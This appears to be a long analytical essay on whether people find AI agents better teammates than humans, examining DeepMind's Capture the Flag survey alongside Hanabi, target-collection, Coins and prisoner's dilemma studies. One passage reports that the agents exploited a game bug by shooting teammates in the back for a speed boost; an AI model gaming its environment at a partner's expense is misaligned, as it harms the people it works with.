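MIT Technology Review's phrase "better teammates than most people" and the preference that Lu reported both go beyond the blog post. Lu quoted two of the researchers, so the survey may also have asked about preference, but the blog post does not mention such a question. Tom's Hardware reported that most players had rated the agents more collaborative, though the blog post does not mention a majority. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Is Learning Teamwork by Dominating in Multiplayer Video Games* stayed closer to the blog post, but said that players "found" the bots more collaborative than their real-life teammates.

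If DeepMind compared average ratings, a higher average for the agents does not mean that most players rated them higher. Suppose six out of ten players rate their human teammates one point above the agents, and the other four rate the agents four points above the humans. The agents' average is then one point higher, even though most players found the humans more collaborative.

A higher average score would not mean that the agents were more collaborative than most people. If the agents scored 5, six human players scored 5.5 and two scored 1, the human average would be about 4.4. The agents would beat that average while scoring lower than six of the eight people. Something like this could easily have happened in DeepMind's tournament, where the players' skill varied widely and a few weak players may have been frustrating to play with.

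### Which agents the players rated

Kelleher reported the survey result before DeepMind had published anything about response-delayed agents, so the players almost certainly rated agents that reacted at full speed. Lu conflated the rated agents with the delayed ones, as did Tom's Hardware, which gave the rating straight after mentioning the delayed agents. The blog post gives no ratings for the matches with delayed agents, so it is unknown whether people would also find an agent more collaborative than a person if it reacted as slowly as a person.

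The tournament also included simpler agents that lacked the slow part of the network, and DeepMind did not publish a separate rating for them. The two versions were probably closer to each other in speed and aim than either was to a person, but they differed in how well they worked in pairs. In Jaderberg and colleagues' flag-carrying test without opponents, pairs of full agents scored 37 flags per match and pairs of simpler agents scored 23. If players had rated the full agents clearly higher, that would have been some evidence that the players noticed coordination as well as quick reactions.

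### How much 40 players can show

With seven games per person, DeepMind could have collected at most 280 ratings of a teammate. If the three kinds of teammate came up equally often, about 93 of these ratings were of FTW agents and 93 were of people, or between two and three of each per player. Each player would have had a (2/3)⁷, or about 6%, chance of never getting a particular kind of teammate, so about two of the 40 players probably never had an FTW agent on their team, and another two never had a human teammate.

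The ratings were also not independent. A generous player gives everyone high marks, and a poor player lowers the human average once for each person who gets them as a teammate. When two people play together, both of their ratings come from the same match, so a heavy defeat may lower both. Since the people played in separate groups of eight, each could meet only seven others.

Counting each player once is safer. If DeepMind had asked all 40 players which kind of teammate was more collaborative, and 21 had chosen the agents, the sentence in the blog post would have been true. But if players had no real tendency either way, a split of 26 to 14 or wider would still occur about 8% of the time. The agents would have needed 27 votes to meet the usual standard for ruling out chance, a probability below 5%.

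Later researchers did publish statistical tests of people's preferences. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* reports that people significantly preferred one kind of agent to another (p = 0.003), even though teams with either kind scored about equally well. If people had no real preference, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. DeepMind's survey may have found an equally clear difference, but readers can't tell without the number of answers or a test.

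### What random, unlabelled teammates can establish

The tournament assigned teams at random, so the agents had no systematic advantage in their partners or opponents. If the players answered before finding out which teammates were agents, a general liking or dislike of machines could have affected the ratings only through the players' guesses about which teammates were agents.

McKee and colleagues warn that people asked which agent they prefer may give the answer they think the researchers want. Hiding the agents' identity also makes this harder, because participants do not know which teammate is which.

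If the difference was larger than chance would produce, random assignment means something about the agents caused it. But the agents differed from people in skill, speed, aim and movement, and their teams won more often. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) suggests that individual ability may explain the match results in Capture the Flag. Ability may also explain the ratings, because players may think a teammate who keeps scoring is good at teamwork.

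The human teammates were also at a disadvantage that had little to do with how well people can collaborate. They had had little practice, and they were not allowed to talk, which is how two people usually divide up work. The ban on talking didn't handicap the agents. A skilled human partner who could talk might have earned a much higher rating.

The players probably spent only ten or fifteen minutes with each kind of teammate, so their answers were first impressions. With more time, they might have learned to use an agent's habits, or become annoyed that it never adjusted to theirs.

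### A study that could separate the explanations

A better study would compare teammates that differ in one main respect at a time:

| Comparison | What a difference in ratings would suggest |
|---|---|
| Full-speed agent and response-delayed agent | Fast reactions affect the rating |
| Agent from an earlier point in training and a person of equal skill | Players respond to something other than skill |
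| Ordinary agent and an agent trained without being able to see its teammate | Players notice whether a teammate responds to them |
| Human teammate who cannot talk and one who can | The ban on talking lowered the human ratings |

The players would not know what kind of teammate they had, except in the last comparison, where speech would reveal which teammate was human. Each teammate would be a new partner on a new map, as in DeepMind's tournament.

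All the teams should face the same two opponents, a weaker one that most teams beat and a stronger one that most teams lose to. The researchers could then compare ratings from matches that ended in similar scores. This would stop the result of the match from deciding the rating by itself. Skill would still have some effect, because a player who wins with a weak teammate has usually done more of the work. *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games* (2023) describes a test with several of these features, in a battle game for teams of five. Its 30 participants, half from the top 1% of players and half from the top 30%, always faced the same opposing team. They reported their preferences after each test without knowing which kind of agent they had played with.

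After every match, players would rate their agreement with separate statements, such as "my teammate reacted to what I was doing" and "my teammate played well". *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar survey of 241 people who played the cooperative card game Hanabi, with questions about preference, trust and predictability, among other things. One of the eight agents in that study chose its moves at random. A Capture the Flag study could include a random teammate as a check on the survey. If players rated it almost as highly as the others, the questions would not be measuring much.

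People's choices are a useful supplement to their survey answers. In McKee and colleagues' third experiment, 301 people each played one round with an agent and then decided whether to play the next round with it or alone. A similar Capture the Flag study could let players keep their teammate or get a new one at random. Some players should also play with the same partner over several evenings and answer the same questions each time, to show whether their first impression lasts.

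The researchers should record how well both the person and the team play. *Human–AI collaboration* reports people's and agents' scores separately, and the agent that ignored its partner's intentions scored highest while its human partners did worst. A Capture the Flag team might likewise win with an agent that gets in its partner's way, and the researchers could not detect that interference from the team's score alone.

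The number of players needed depends on how small a difference the researchers want to be able to find. If everyone rates both kinds of teammate, a rough formula is:

n = (2.8 / d)²

Here n is the number of players needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the two ratings at the usual 5% significance level. The effect size, d, is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of that difference across players. With 40 players, d has to be about 0.44, a moderately large effect, to have that chance of being detected. A d of 0.25 requires about 125 players.

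Comparing the ordinary agent with the one that cannot see its teammate would most directly test whether players were rating cooperation. If players rated the agent that cannot see them as highly as the ordinary one after matches with similar scores, the ordinary agent's rating probably had little to do with how it responded to them. If they rated it clearly lower, they were probably noticing how the ordinary agent moved and acted around them.

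## What in the agents' play could have looked like teamwork?

Players in DeepMind's tournament often couldn't see their teammate because the maze walls were in the way. But the screen showed the status of the team and the flags, and a scoreboard listed players' points, so a person could tell that their partner had taken or returned a flag without seeing it happen.

In the matches with response-delayed agents, the agents handled flags more often on average than people did, both as a person's teammates and as opponents, according to a bar chart in Jaderberg and colleagues' blog post. The agents that people rated in 2018 reacted faster and were harder to beat, so they probably handled flags at least as often as the delayed agents.

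Recovering the team's own flag is especially likely to look like help, because a partner waiting at home with the enemy flag can then score immediately.

Some of the agents' behavior would have looked unfriendly. Smithsonian magazine reported that they discovered and exploited a bug in which shooting a teammate in the back produced a burst of speed. It is unclear whether they did this to human teammates. Someone who did not know about the bug would probably have thought the shot was a mistake.

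### Sorting play into 32 behaviours

DeepMind wanted to describe how the agents played without deciding in advance what to look for. It cut matches into two-second clips of 30 steps each and described each step with 56 yes-or-no facts from the game engine, such as whether the player was in its home base, could see its teammate or had just picked up a flag. A neural network compressed each clip into 128 numbers. The researchers then used a statistical method to sort 400,000 clips into 32 groups of similar ones, and interpreted the groups.

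In home base defence, a player guards its own flag. In opponent base camping, it waits in the enemy base for the flag to reappear. In teammate following, it stays close to its partner, for instance while the partner carries a flag home. These labels describe only how the behaviour looks in the clips and don't identify its cause. Two agents that take the same corridor for separate reasons could look much like a carrier and an escort.

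Camping appeared early in training. Following became very common midway through and then mostly disappeared. Home base defence increased again towards the end, as the agents' internal penalty for an enemy capture grew.

DeepMind also used the 32 groups to compare agents with people. The share of time a player spends on each behaviour gives a profile, and the Hellinger distance measures how far apart two profiles are:

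H(p, q) = √(1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ))

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of time that two players spend on behaviour i, and Σ sums over all behaviours. The distance is 0 if the two profiles are identical and 1 if they share no behaviours. With only two behaviours, the distance between a player who splits their time equally and one who splits it 90 to 10 is about 0.33.

By this measure, the FTW agent played most like people after 200,000 of its 450,000 training games. The agents had overtaken the strong human players shortly before then, so the similarity may partly reflect equal skill. Players of similar skill probably carry flags, and wait to re-enter the game after being tagged, about equally often.

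The blog post presents following teammates and camping as humanlike behaviours that the agents learned, but the people in the tournament presumably played with fully trained agents. These had largely stopped following teammates, and they played less like people overall than they had earlier in training. This makes it less likely that the players were responding to humanlike helpfulness. If they liked a partner who stayed close and moved as a person would, they should have preferred an agent from the middle of training, but DeepMind published no ratings of such an agent.

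The agents' profiles come from matches in which two copies of an agent played against mid-level scripted bots. An agent might have followed a slow or hesitant human partner either more or less than it followed its own copy.

### Did a division of labour replace following?

According to Jaderberg and colleagues, the agents followed their teammates less as they learned to cooperate in a more complementary way. This makes sense in Capture the Flag, where two players who move together can cover only one place at a time.

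*MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026) reports a similar result from 7,200 team battles among nine entrants in a different game. The stronger teams tended to combine their abilities more, doing more damage to enemies that a teammate had already slowed down. This damage had a correlation of 0.88 with a team's Elo rating, where 1 would mean that every stronger team did more of it. Attacking at the same time had almost no correlation with the rating (−0.02).

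The behaviour profiles describe one player at a time, so they cannot show whether the FTW agents did this too. Suppose two agents each spend half their time defending. If they choose independently, both are away from their base a quarter of the time, and both are in it another quarter. If they take turns perfectly, exactly one is always in the base. The profiles are the same in both cases, even though only the agents that take turns are dividing the work.

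To distinguish them, DeepMind would have needed to record what both teammates were doing at the same moment. *Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players* (2024) does this for another shooting game. It defines five flanking and six spreading formations, counts the rounds in which each occurs, and compares the counts with human play. A program that had learned how to move differed from the human counts by a median of 27% for flanking and 13% for spreading. Two scripted programs differed by 55% and 58% for flanking, and by 42% and 87% for spreading. For Capture the Flag, researchers could count how often one partner attacks while the other guards, and compare this with the count for pairs of players taken from unrelated matches.

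### Carrying flags without opponents

DeepMind's most direct test of coordination was the flag-carrying game without opponents, which it called fetch. Two copies of the same agent had five minutes to bring home as many flags as they could on unfamiliar indoor maps. Jaderberg and colleagues ran ten thousand matches and also trained two kinds of agent on fetch alone, for comparison:

| Agent | Flags per match after training on Capture the Flag | Flags per match after training only on fetch |
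|---|---|---|
| FTW | 37 | 44 |
| FTW without the slow part | 23 | 30 |
| Population with game points | 14 | not tested |
| Self-play with game points | 9 | not tested |
| Scripted bots (no training) | 14 | not applicable |

A pair of FTW agents scored about once every eight seconds. Teamwork could help them score this often by having one agent wait in the opponents' base while the other carries the flag home. If running from one base to the other takes T seconds, a single player needs 2T seconds for each capture, T to reach the flag and T to bring it back. A partner already waiting in the far base can start the next run home as soon as the flag reappears, so the pair can score every T seconds, twice as often as a single player.

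DeepMind observed the camping behaviour only in agents with both a fast and a slow part. Jaderberg and colleagues attributed these agents' higher score to a coordination strategy that the simpler versions had not learned. But the full agents may also have been better at finding their way. Once they had found the entrances to the two bases, they mostly recalled memories formed there, which probably helped them return without searching.

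The scripted bots had access to the whole map and still scored only 14, so knowing the way is not enough for a high score. But they may have lost time in other ways, such as guarding a flag that nobody was coming to steal. Scores for a single agent playing alone would help separate navigation from teamwork. If one FTW agent and one simpler agent each scored about 18 flags alone, the difference between 37 and 23 would come almost entirely from how the pairs worked together.

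Even then, fetch would test only coordination between copies. Each agent's partner ran at the same speed, favoured the same kinds of route and had the same habit of waiting for the flag. A human partner might stay at the home base after scoring, or stop to look for the agent, which would interrupt the relay. DeepMind could have had people play fetch with an agent, but its published scores are for machines only.

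### How the agents kept track of a teammate

Cooperating with a partner usually requires information about what the partner is doing. To see whether the FTW agent's network contained this information, DeepMind wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether the agent had recently seen its teammate, and applied each to five points in time, from the recent past to the near future. It then tested whether a simple statistical model could predict the answers from the network's internal activity. The agents came to represent useful facts about the flags before they represented their teammate's situation.

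One of the network's units, or artificial neurons, was active only when the agent's teammate was holding a flag. After 45,000 games, this information was already present but spread over many units, and by about 200,000 games a single unit represented it. DeepMind called a unit "distinctly selective" if its activity alone gave the right answer about some fact of the game more than 97% of the time over 100 matches. The FTW agent had four such units, for various facts, and the agent trained by self-play with game points had two.

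The screen displays the status of the flags, so the agent could have used that information, and the unit does not show that it was watching its teammate. DeepMind examined a similar unit, which tracked whether an opponent was holding a flag, and found that it responded to the carrier at one moment and to the on-screen information at another. The teammate unit may have worked the same way.

It is also unclear how the agent used the information. Jaderberg and colleagues did not report switching the unit off during play to see what changed. If the agent had then stopped going to the enemy base while its teammate carried a flag home, the unit would have been part of how the two coordinated. If nothing had changed, the agent might have been using the same information elsewhere in the network or ignoring it.

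### Were the agents really collaborating?

Mark Riedl objected that the agents only responded to the game and exchanged no messages. The New York Times adds that their play looks like collaboration because each agent individually understands the game so well. Smithsonian, summarizing Riedl's view, also mentions a lack of intentional cooperation, which is a separate objection.

The agents sent each other no messages, but that counts against collaboration only if collaboration requires them. Biologists use the word more broadly. *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* defines collaborative hunting by the different and complementary roles that predators play. An agent can also collaborate while responding to the game, because its teammate is part of the game. For example, it does both when it stays to guard because its partner has gone to attack.

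Riedl's point about individual understanding is harder to dismiss. In fetch, two agents could form an efficient relay without knowing anything about each other if each followed the rule "go to the flag's base and wait there until it appears". Two players doing better than one doesn't prove that they cooperated, either. In the hunting study, two predators succeeded more often than one, but so would two that ignored each other. If each had a 50% chance of catching the prey, at least one would succeed 75% of the time.

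Max Jaderberg replied that waiting in the enemy base means relying on teammates. This is partly right, since a flag that a teammate has taken will not reappear by itself. But the flag reappears both when the teammate captures it and when an opponent tags the teammate and returns the dropped flag, so waiting can help even if the teammate fails. The agent may have learned only that missing flags tend to come back.

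The comparison between versions of the agent also weakens Jaderberg's argument. The version without the slow part trained with a changing set of teammates and had its own internal rewards, but DeepMind did not see it camping. This suggests that camping depended on the ability to stick to a plan for several uneventful seconds, not just on having a teammate to rely on.

Jaderberg's claim would have better support if the agents' waiting depended on what their teammate was doing. The New York Times described agents racing to the enemy base just before a teammate scored, which is closer to this kind of evidence, but it gave no measure of how often this happened. DeepMind could have compared how often an agent went to the enemy base when its teammate was nearly home with the flag, when the teammate had only just picked it up, and when the flag was lying in a corridor.

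On the published evidence, the agents' play depended on having a teammate who took flags, but it is unclear whether they adjusted to what a particular teammate was about to do. A person playing with them could hardly have noticed whether they did. A player who scores and finds their partner already holding the next flag will probably be pleased, whether the partner anticipated the capture or always waits where the flag appears.

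### Were they more goal-directed?

Wojciech Czarnecki suggested to Lu that the agents were more goal-directed and cooperative. Calling them cooperative comes close to restating what the players had said, but goal-directedness is a separate explanation that researchers can test.

A teammate that keeps heading for a flag can seem committed to the team, even if it pays little attention to anyone else. This fits much of what DeepMind observed. The agents with delayed reactions did more with the flags than people did, and the full-speed agents' memory seems to have helped them return to bases they had already found. Their human partners had played only a few games and were probably often lost, which could have made the agents seem more committed in comparison.

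To test this, researchers could record how much of the time each teammate moved closer to a useful place, such as the enemy flag when nobody had it, or home when carrying it. They could also compare the length of each run with the shortest possible route. If Czarnecki's explanation is right, the agents should do better than people on these measures, and players should give higher ratings to more goal-directed teammates, whether human or agent.

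Such a correlation would not be enough, because goal-directed players also tend to win. An experiment could compare two versions of the same agent, one of which took occasional detours but had slightly better aim, so that both won equally often and handled about as many flags. If people rated the more direct version as more collaborative, that would be good evidence for Czarnecki's explanation. If they rated the two about the same, the original agents' high ratings would more likely have come from their success than from how purposeful they looked.

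## Do people rate a machine teammate by results or by how it behaves?

The simplest explanation of the collaboration rating is that people credit whoever helps them win. Teams of one person and one FTW agent did better than teams of two people, so DeepMind's players may have called the agents collaborative because those matches went well. If people judge teammates this way, ratings should rise and fall with the team's results, and teammates who produce the same results should get similar ratings. DeepMind did not publish ratings alongside match results, but researchers using other games have recorded both.

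### Scores and ratings in Hanabi

In one such experiment, a 2025 study by Siu and colleagues, 241 people played the card game Hanabi with software partners. Two players work together to build five piles of cards, one for each colour, running from 1 to 5. They can see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses up a hint token to point out every card of one colour or one number in the partner's hand. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that does not fit on a pile, and the game ends when all three are gone. The players have no opponents and share a score of one point for each card on the piles, up to 25.

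Siu and colleagues chose eight agents that differed in both skill and design:

| Agent | How it chooses its moves | Average score with a copy of itself | Average score with unrelated agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandomBot | Picks any legal move at random | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| HolmesBot | Hand-written rules, with inferences about its own cards | 20.7 | 6.2 |
| SmartBot | Hand-written rules based on common human habits | 23.3 | 10.4 |
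| Other-Play | Reinforcement learning designed for unfamiliar partners | 23.9 | 16.4 |
| Any-Play | Reinforcement learning with an extra reward for diversity | 23.1 | 16.1 |
| Off-Belief 1 | Reinforcement learning that relies only on the facts of the game | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Off-Belief 2 | The same, but assumes a partner like Off-Belief 1 | 23.4 | 14.8 |
| Off-Belief 4 | The same, but assumes a partner like Off-Belief 3 | 24.2 | 13.5 |

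Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, and knew them only as the first and second bot. The first game with each was practice. Participants earned an extra dollar for every point of their average score in the other games, so they had a reason to want a partner who scored well. After each set of games, they rated their agreement with statements about the bot on a seven-point scale. Six of the statements covered teamwork, trust, predictability, how well the person and the bot understood each other's intentions, and whether the team would do well in future. Siu and colleagues added up the answers to these six to get a teamwork rating from 0 to 35.

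The team's score correlated at only 0.35 with the teamwork rating. Part of that correlation was due to RandomBot, which people rated lowest. Without RandomBot, the correlation fell to 0.20, so score accounted for only about 4% of the variation in ratings. A team that scored ten more points rated its bot about two points higher out of 35.

These figures probably understate how much a good result affects any one person's opinion. Some people rate more harshly than others, and results over three games of Hanabi depend partly on the deal, so the correlation is weaker than it would otherwise be. But winning doesn't explain the differences between agents well. Other-Play and Any-Play had the best scores with unrelated agents, yet people gave them low ratings, while the Off-Belief agents got some of the highest ratings.

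People seemed to rate an agent much lower when it made obvious mistakes. One such mistake is discarding a card that the hints have already shown can go on a pile, which gives up a point for no reason. With RandomBot left out, each additional percentage point of these discards went with a drop of 9 points in the teamwork rating, about a quarter of the scale. But none of the other seven agents discarded playable cards more than about 0.5% of the time, so these mistakes can account for differences of at most four or five points between them. The rate of these discards had a correlation of −0.20 with the rating, about as strong as that of the team's score.

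People could also press a button when their partner made a questionable move. Of the presses that came after an agent played a card, 43% were for a card that hints had already shown to be unplayable, so people noticed these errors as they happened. It is less clear that the errors determined the ratings. When RandomBot was excluded, how often an agent played unplayable cards in games with other agents did not significantly predict how people rated it. With only seven agents left, it is also hard to separate the effect of one habit from the other differences between them.

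### High scores with an unpopular partner

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with SmartBot and three with Other-Play, without telling them which was which. The researchers expected Other-Play to score higher and be more popular, since its training was meant to prepare it for unfamiliar partners. The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player.

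Three participants expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot even though they had scored far more with Other-Play. Each had reached 24 points, one short of the maximum, in a game with Other-Play. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play, against 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. Three people is a small sample, but their preferences are the opposite of what we would expect if people preferred the teammate they did better with.

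The ratings after each game help explain this. People agreed more that the team was playing well when the score was higher, although the correlation was modest (0.28). Their ratings of how well the agent was playing had no significant correlation with the score, so they could recognise a good result without crediting the agent for it.

One participant complained about Other-Play's response to hints: "I gave him information and he just throws it away". People also misunderstood Other-Play's hints. Some versions use a hint about colour to tell their partner to discard the fifth card, a convention that a person has no way of guessing.

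The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced at Hanabi rated Other-Play much lower than the ten novices did on teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Experienced players know what a sensible partner would do with a hint, so they notice when an agent does something else. The novices rated the two agents similarly, which people judging by the score would also have done. DeepMind's players were used to first-person games but had played only two practice matches of this one, so the novices may be the better guide to how those players judged their teammates.

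### Taking the other player's targets

Hanabi makes it hard to separate behaviour from results, because a bad move usually lowers the score. *Human–AI collaboration* describes a 2025 experiment that came closer to separating them. Its 287 participants played a game in which targets worth different numbers of points drift across a circular field. A player clicks on a target, and their marker moves to intercept it. The agent collects targets on the same field, and the aim is to maximise the team score. If the agent catches a target that the person is already heading for, the person has wasted the trip.

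The researchers wrote five versions of one planning program. Each person got two of them, played a three-minute round with each and chose the one they preferred. They did this once with up to five targets on the field and once with up to fifteen.

| Agent | Behaviour | Chosen, five targets | Chosen, fifteen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Plans its own best route and ignores the person | 20% | 23% |
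| Omit | Leaves the targets that the person is about to catch | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Like Omit, but also stays in the other half of the field | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Like Omit, but waits about as long as the person does between targets | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but goes for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

The percentages show how often people chose each agent over the others. The Ignorant agent was the least popular in both conditions, even though its teams had the highest average score with five targets, with Omit's teams close behind. With fifteen targets, Omit's teams were slightly ahead, but the difference was too small to be reliable.

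Ignorant and Omit planned their routes in the same way and produced similar team scores, but Omit avoided the person's targets. After playing with both, 82% of people chose Omit when there were five targets and 71% when there were fifteen. Some participants wrote that the agents they rejected seemed to be competing with them. In this game, people cared about how a partner behaved even when it made little difference to the result.

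Their preference for an accommodating partner depended on the number of targets, however. When targets were scarce, Bottom-Feeder was the most popular agent, and it left the valuable ones to the person. With fifteen targets, there were plenty for both players, and an agent that kept collecting the least valuable ones helped little. People then rated it less competent than any other agent, and most chose a different partner.

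Neither player's score had a clear effect on people's choices once a statistical model accounted for the other measures. People were more likely to choose an agent whose score was close to their own, and they minded being behind the agent more than being ahead of it. When targets were scarce, people also avoided agents that took targets the person was heading for. Together, the scores and the measures of interference predicted 62% of choices, compared with 50% by chance. People's answers to a questionnaire about the agents predicted 84% with five targets and 81% with fifteen. This comparison favors the questionnaire, because people filled it in just before choosing and may have expressed the same overall liking in both.

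People's dislike of being outscored makes DeepMind's finding more surprising. The FTW agents were far better than their human partners, and a person who set off for the enemy flag would often have found that the agent had already taken it. The results from the target game suggest that this should have made the agents unpopular. The difference may be that Capture the Flag has an opposing team, so a partner who takes most of the points is a great help to the player, rather than their only rival as in the target game.

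### Warmth, competence and score

In 2022, McKee and colleagues ran three studies, with 501 people in total, to test people's preferences in Coins, a game where the players' interests conflict. A player gets a point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Two of the four agents played for both players' rewards and two played only for their own. One agent of each kind made random moves half the time, which made it clumsy.

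In the first two studies, people said which of two agents they preferred, and in the third they chose whether to keep their agent. With each additional point of perceived warmth, the odds of preferring or keeping an agent rose by a factor of 2.23, 2.63 and 2.10 in the three studies. With each additional point that the person scored in the game, the odds rose by a factor of only 1.12, 1.06 and 1.06.

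A point on a five-point rating scale is a much bigger step than a point in a game where people collect many coins, so these figures exaggerate the difference. McKee and colleagues also calculated the effect of an increase of one standard deviation, the typical spread of each measure, with all three measures in the same model:

| Study | People | Perceived warmth | Person's own score | Perceived competence |
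|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 101 | 3.02 | 2.13 | 0.85 |
| Second | 99 | 5.56 | 1.50 | 0.80 |
| Third | 301 | 2.27 | 1.47 | no significant effect |

Warmth was the best predictor in all three studies, but people's own scores also mattered. In the first two studies, people preferred agents that seemed less competent (odds ratios below 1), which McKee and colleagues had not expected. A likely reason is that a selfish player does more damage if it is good at the game, and people did prefer the clumsy selfish agent to the efficient one. In Capture the Flag, a teammate's skill nearly always helps, so there is little reason to think that the FTW agents' competence counted against them.

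Liking a partner is also different from finding it cooperative. To measure cooperativeness more directly, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, had 94 students play Hanabi with three partners: another person, a rule-based agent derived from human play, and an agent that had learned by playing with the rule-based one. The students then rated each partner from 1 to 6 on 14 statements, including one about whether it made its goals clear. The human partners averaged 4.1, the rule-based agent 3.7 and the learned agent 2.4.

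For every kind of partner, these ratings were more closely related to perceived competence than to perceived warmth. With human partners, the correlations were 0.84 for competence and 0.55 for warmth. So when two players share a score, a player who calls their partner cooperative may mostly mean that the partner is good at the game. If DeepMind's human players used "collaborative" in the same way, they could have rated the FTW agents highly for their skill even if the agents seemed indifferent to their partners.

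Attig and colleagues did not compare the ratings with game results, so the students could have judged competence from individual moves rather than from the score. The students rated their own contribution about equally highly with all three partners, but they rated their partner's contribution 4.4 for people and 2.4 for the learned agent. They apparently held their partner responsible when a game went badly.

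### What winning changes

Some evidence supports the idea that people rate a machine teammate by results. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) reports that people who won a game with an AI teammate gave their team an average cohesion score of 2.82, compared with 1.94 among those who lost, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Winners also trusted their teammate more, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. Judging by the reported statistics, the study had only about 20 participants. The winners' teammates may also have worked with them better, so that the same good play produced both the win and the higher rating.

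An experiment can separate the effect of results from the effect of behavior by deciding in advance who wins. *Exploring prosociality in human-robot teams* (Correia, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2019) did this with 70 people, who each joined a team with two robots. In every round, one robot contributed to the team's goal and the other pursued its own. People rated the helpful robot more positively on social qualities whether the team won or lost. When the team lost, the two robots also differed significantly in how competent people thought they were, how much credit or blame they received, and how many people wanted each one as a future partner. These differences were not significant when the team won.

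Both robots were on the same team, so the result of the game could not have caused the difference in their social ratings. Winning seems to have made people less critical. If the same happened in Capture the Flag, players who had just won with an FTW agent might not have thought much about whether it had worked with them or simply played well.

### From these games to Capture the Flag

In the two Hanabi studies by Siu and colleagues and in the target game, people knew that their partners were bots and compared them only with other bots. Their preferences show which bots people like to play with, but not how those bots would have compared with a human partner. Human partners did well in the studies that included them. Attig and colleagues' students rated them highest, although by then the students knew which partner had been human. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) also describes human teammates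 as a strong reference point in three-player teams, in ratings of fluency, trust, satisfaction and how evenly the team shared the work. Neither finding contradicts DeepMind's, since the agents and games differed, but they make it unlikely that people generally find trained agents more cooperative than other people.

A partner's mistakes are also easier to spot in Hanabi than in Capture the Flag. Hanabi players take turns, so each has time to think about the other's move, and a player who has just given a hint can see at once whether their partner ignored it. In Capture the Flag, an agent chooses an action fifteen times a second, often out of its partner's sight. The partner might never find out that it took a wrong turn or left the base at a bad moment, but would notice a capture or a defeat. Results may therefore have counted for more in DeepMind's survey than in Hanabi.

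The gap between good and bad teammates was probably also wider in DeepMind's tournament, which mixed people new to the game with agents that had played 450,000 matches. A player's results could therefore change a lot from one teammate to the next. In Hanabi, the correlation between score and rating was higher when Siu and colleagues included RandomBot, because the results then varied more.

Even a weak correlation between results and ratings could explain why DeepMind's agents were rated higher than human teammates. If ratings depend on results in a roughly linear way, the expected difference in ratings is the correlation multiplied by the difference in results, with both differences measured in standard deviations. Suppose that players' results were 1.5 standard deviations better with an FTW agent than with a human teammate. A correlation of 0.35 would then make the agents' average rating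 about half a standard deviation higher, and a correlation of 0.20 would make it 0.3 higher. DeepMind reported only that the agents' rating was higher, not by how much, so either correlation would be enough. The Hanabi studies are evidence against the idea that people judge a partner by results alone, but they don't show whether results produced this particular difference.

If DeepMind recorded who rated whom, its data could help show whether winning explains the agents' rating. The eight strong human players should have won more often than the other people, so if winning is the explanation, teammates should also have rated them as more collaborative than the others. Only about 19 of the roughly 93 ratings of human teammates would be of these eight players, which is enough for a rough indication but not a firm answer.

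## Would players have said the same if they had known which teammates were machines?

Unlike the players in DeepMind's tournament, people who use an AI teammate outside an experiment nearly always know it is an AI, often because they turned it on themselves. If knowing this is enough to make people rate a teammate lower, the collaboration rating overstates how collaborative people would find the same agents in ordinary use.

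People who know a partner is a machine may give it less credit and more blame, or try less hard to cooperate with it. They may also coordinate badly with it because they can't predict its moves, but that can happen whether or not they know it's a machine.

### The same teammate under two labels

*Choosing human team-mates* (2011) describes the experiment closest to DeepMind's situation. Forty people played a real-time cooperative game twice, once with an AI teammate and once with a teammate they believed to be human. Both teammates were AI and behaved in essentially the same way. Players strongly preferred the supposed human and reported significantly more enjoyment and cooperation in games with that teammate.

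The cooperation result is the most relevant here because it is close to what DeepMind asked about. However, each player compared a "human" with an "AI", which draws attention to the label and may exaggerate its effect.

*Human-AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Game Setting* reports a similar pattern among 164 people who played a word-association game with a partner. Those who believed their partner was human found it more likeable, intelligent and creative, felt more rapport with it and described it in more positive words. Teams won equally often and took about as many turns under either belief, so the difference in ratings did not come from how well the teams played.

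Players can also treat a labelled teammate differently from how they say they do. In *Protecting artificial team-mates* (2012), 32 people played one session with an AI teammate and one with a supposed human. They could protect their teammate by yelling at an enemy to draw its fire. Most said they had done this more for the "human", but the game's logs showed that they had done it more for the AI. If labels distort people's memory of their own actions, they could easily distort people's judgment of how collaborative a teammate was.

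### Holding back from a known machine

The best evidence that people cooperate less with a partner they know is a machine comes from games in which cooperating means giving up a possible gain. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. About half played with another person and half with a bot, a learning program that rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished prolonged betrayal. Within each half, the researchers told some participants truthfully whether their partner was a person or a bot, and told the others the opposite.

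People cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans. Cooperation with bots was about ten percentage points lower when participants knew their partner was a bot than when they thought it was human, which more than cancelled the bots' advantage over human partners. Openly identified bots caught up with human partners only after many rounds, because cooperation between people declined.

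The label had no significant effect in the first round. In the second, it influenced people's choices about half as much as whether their partner had just cooperated. Participants cooperated less with supposed bots throughout the 50 rounds, so experience did not remove the bias. The researchers told 190 people that players did better if they treated the bot as a human, but this made essentially no difference.

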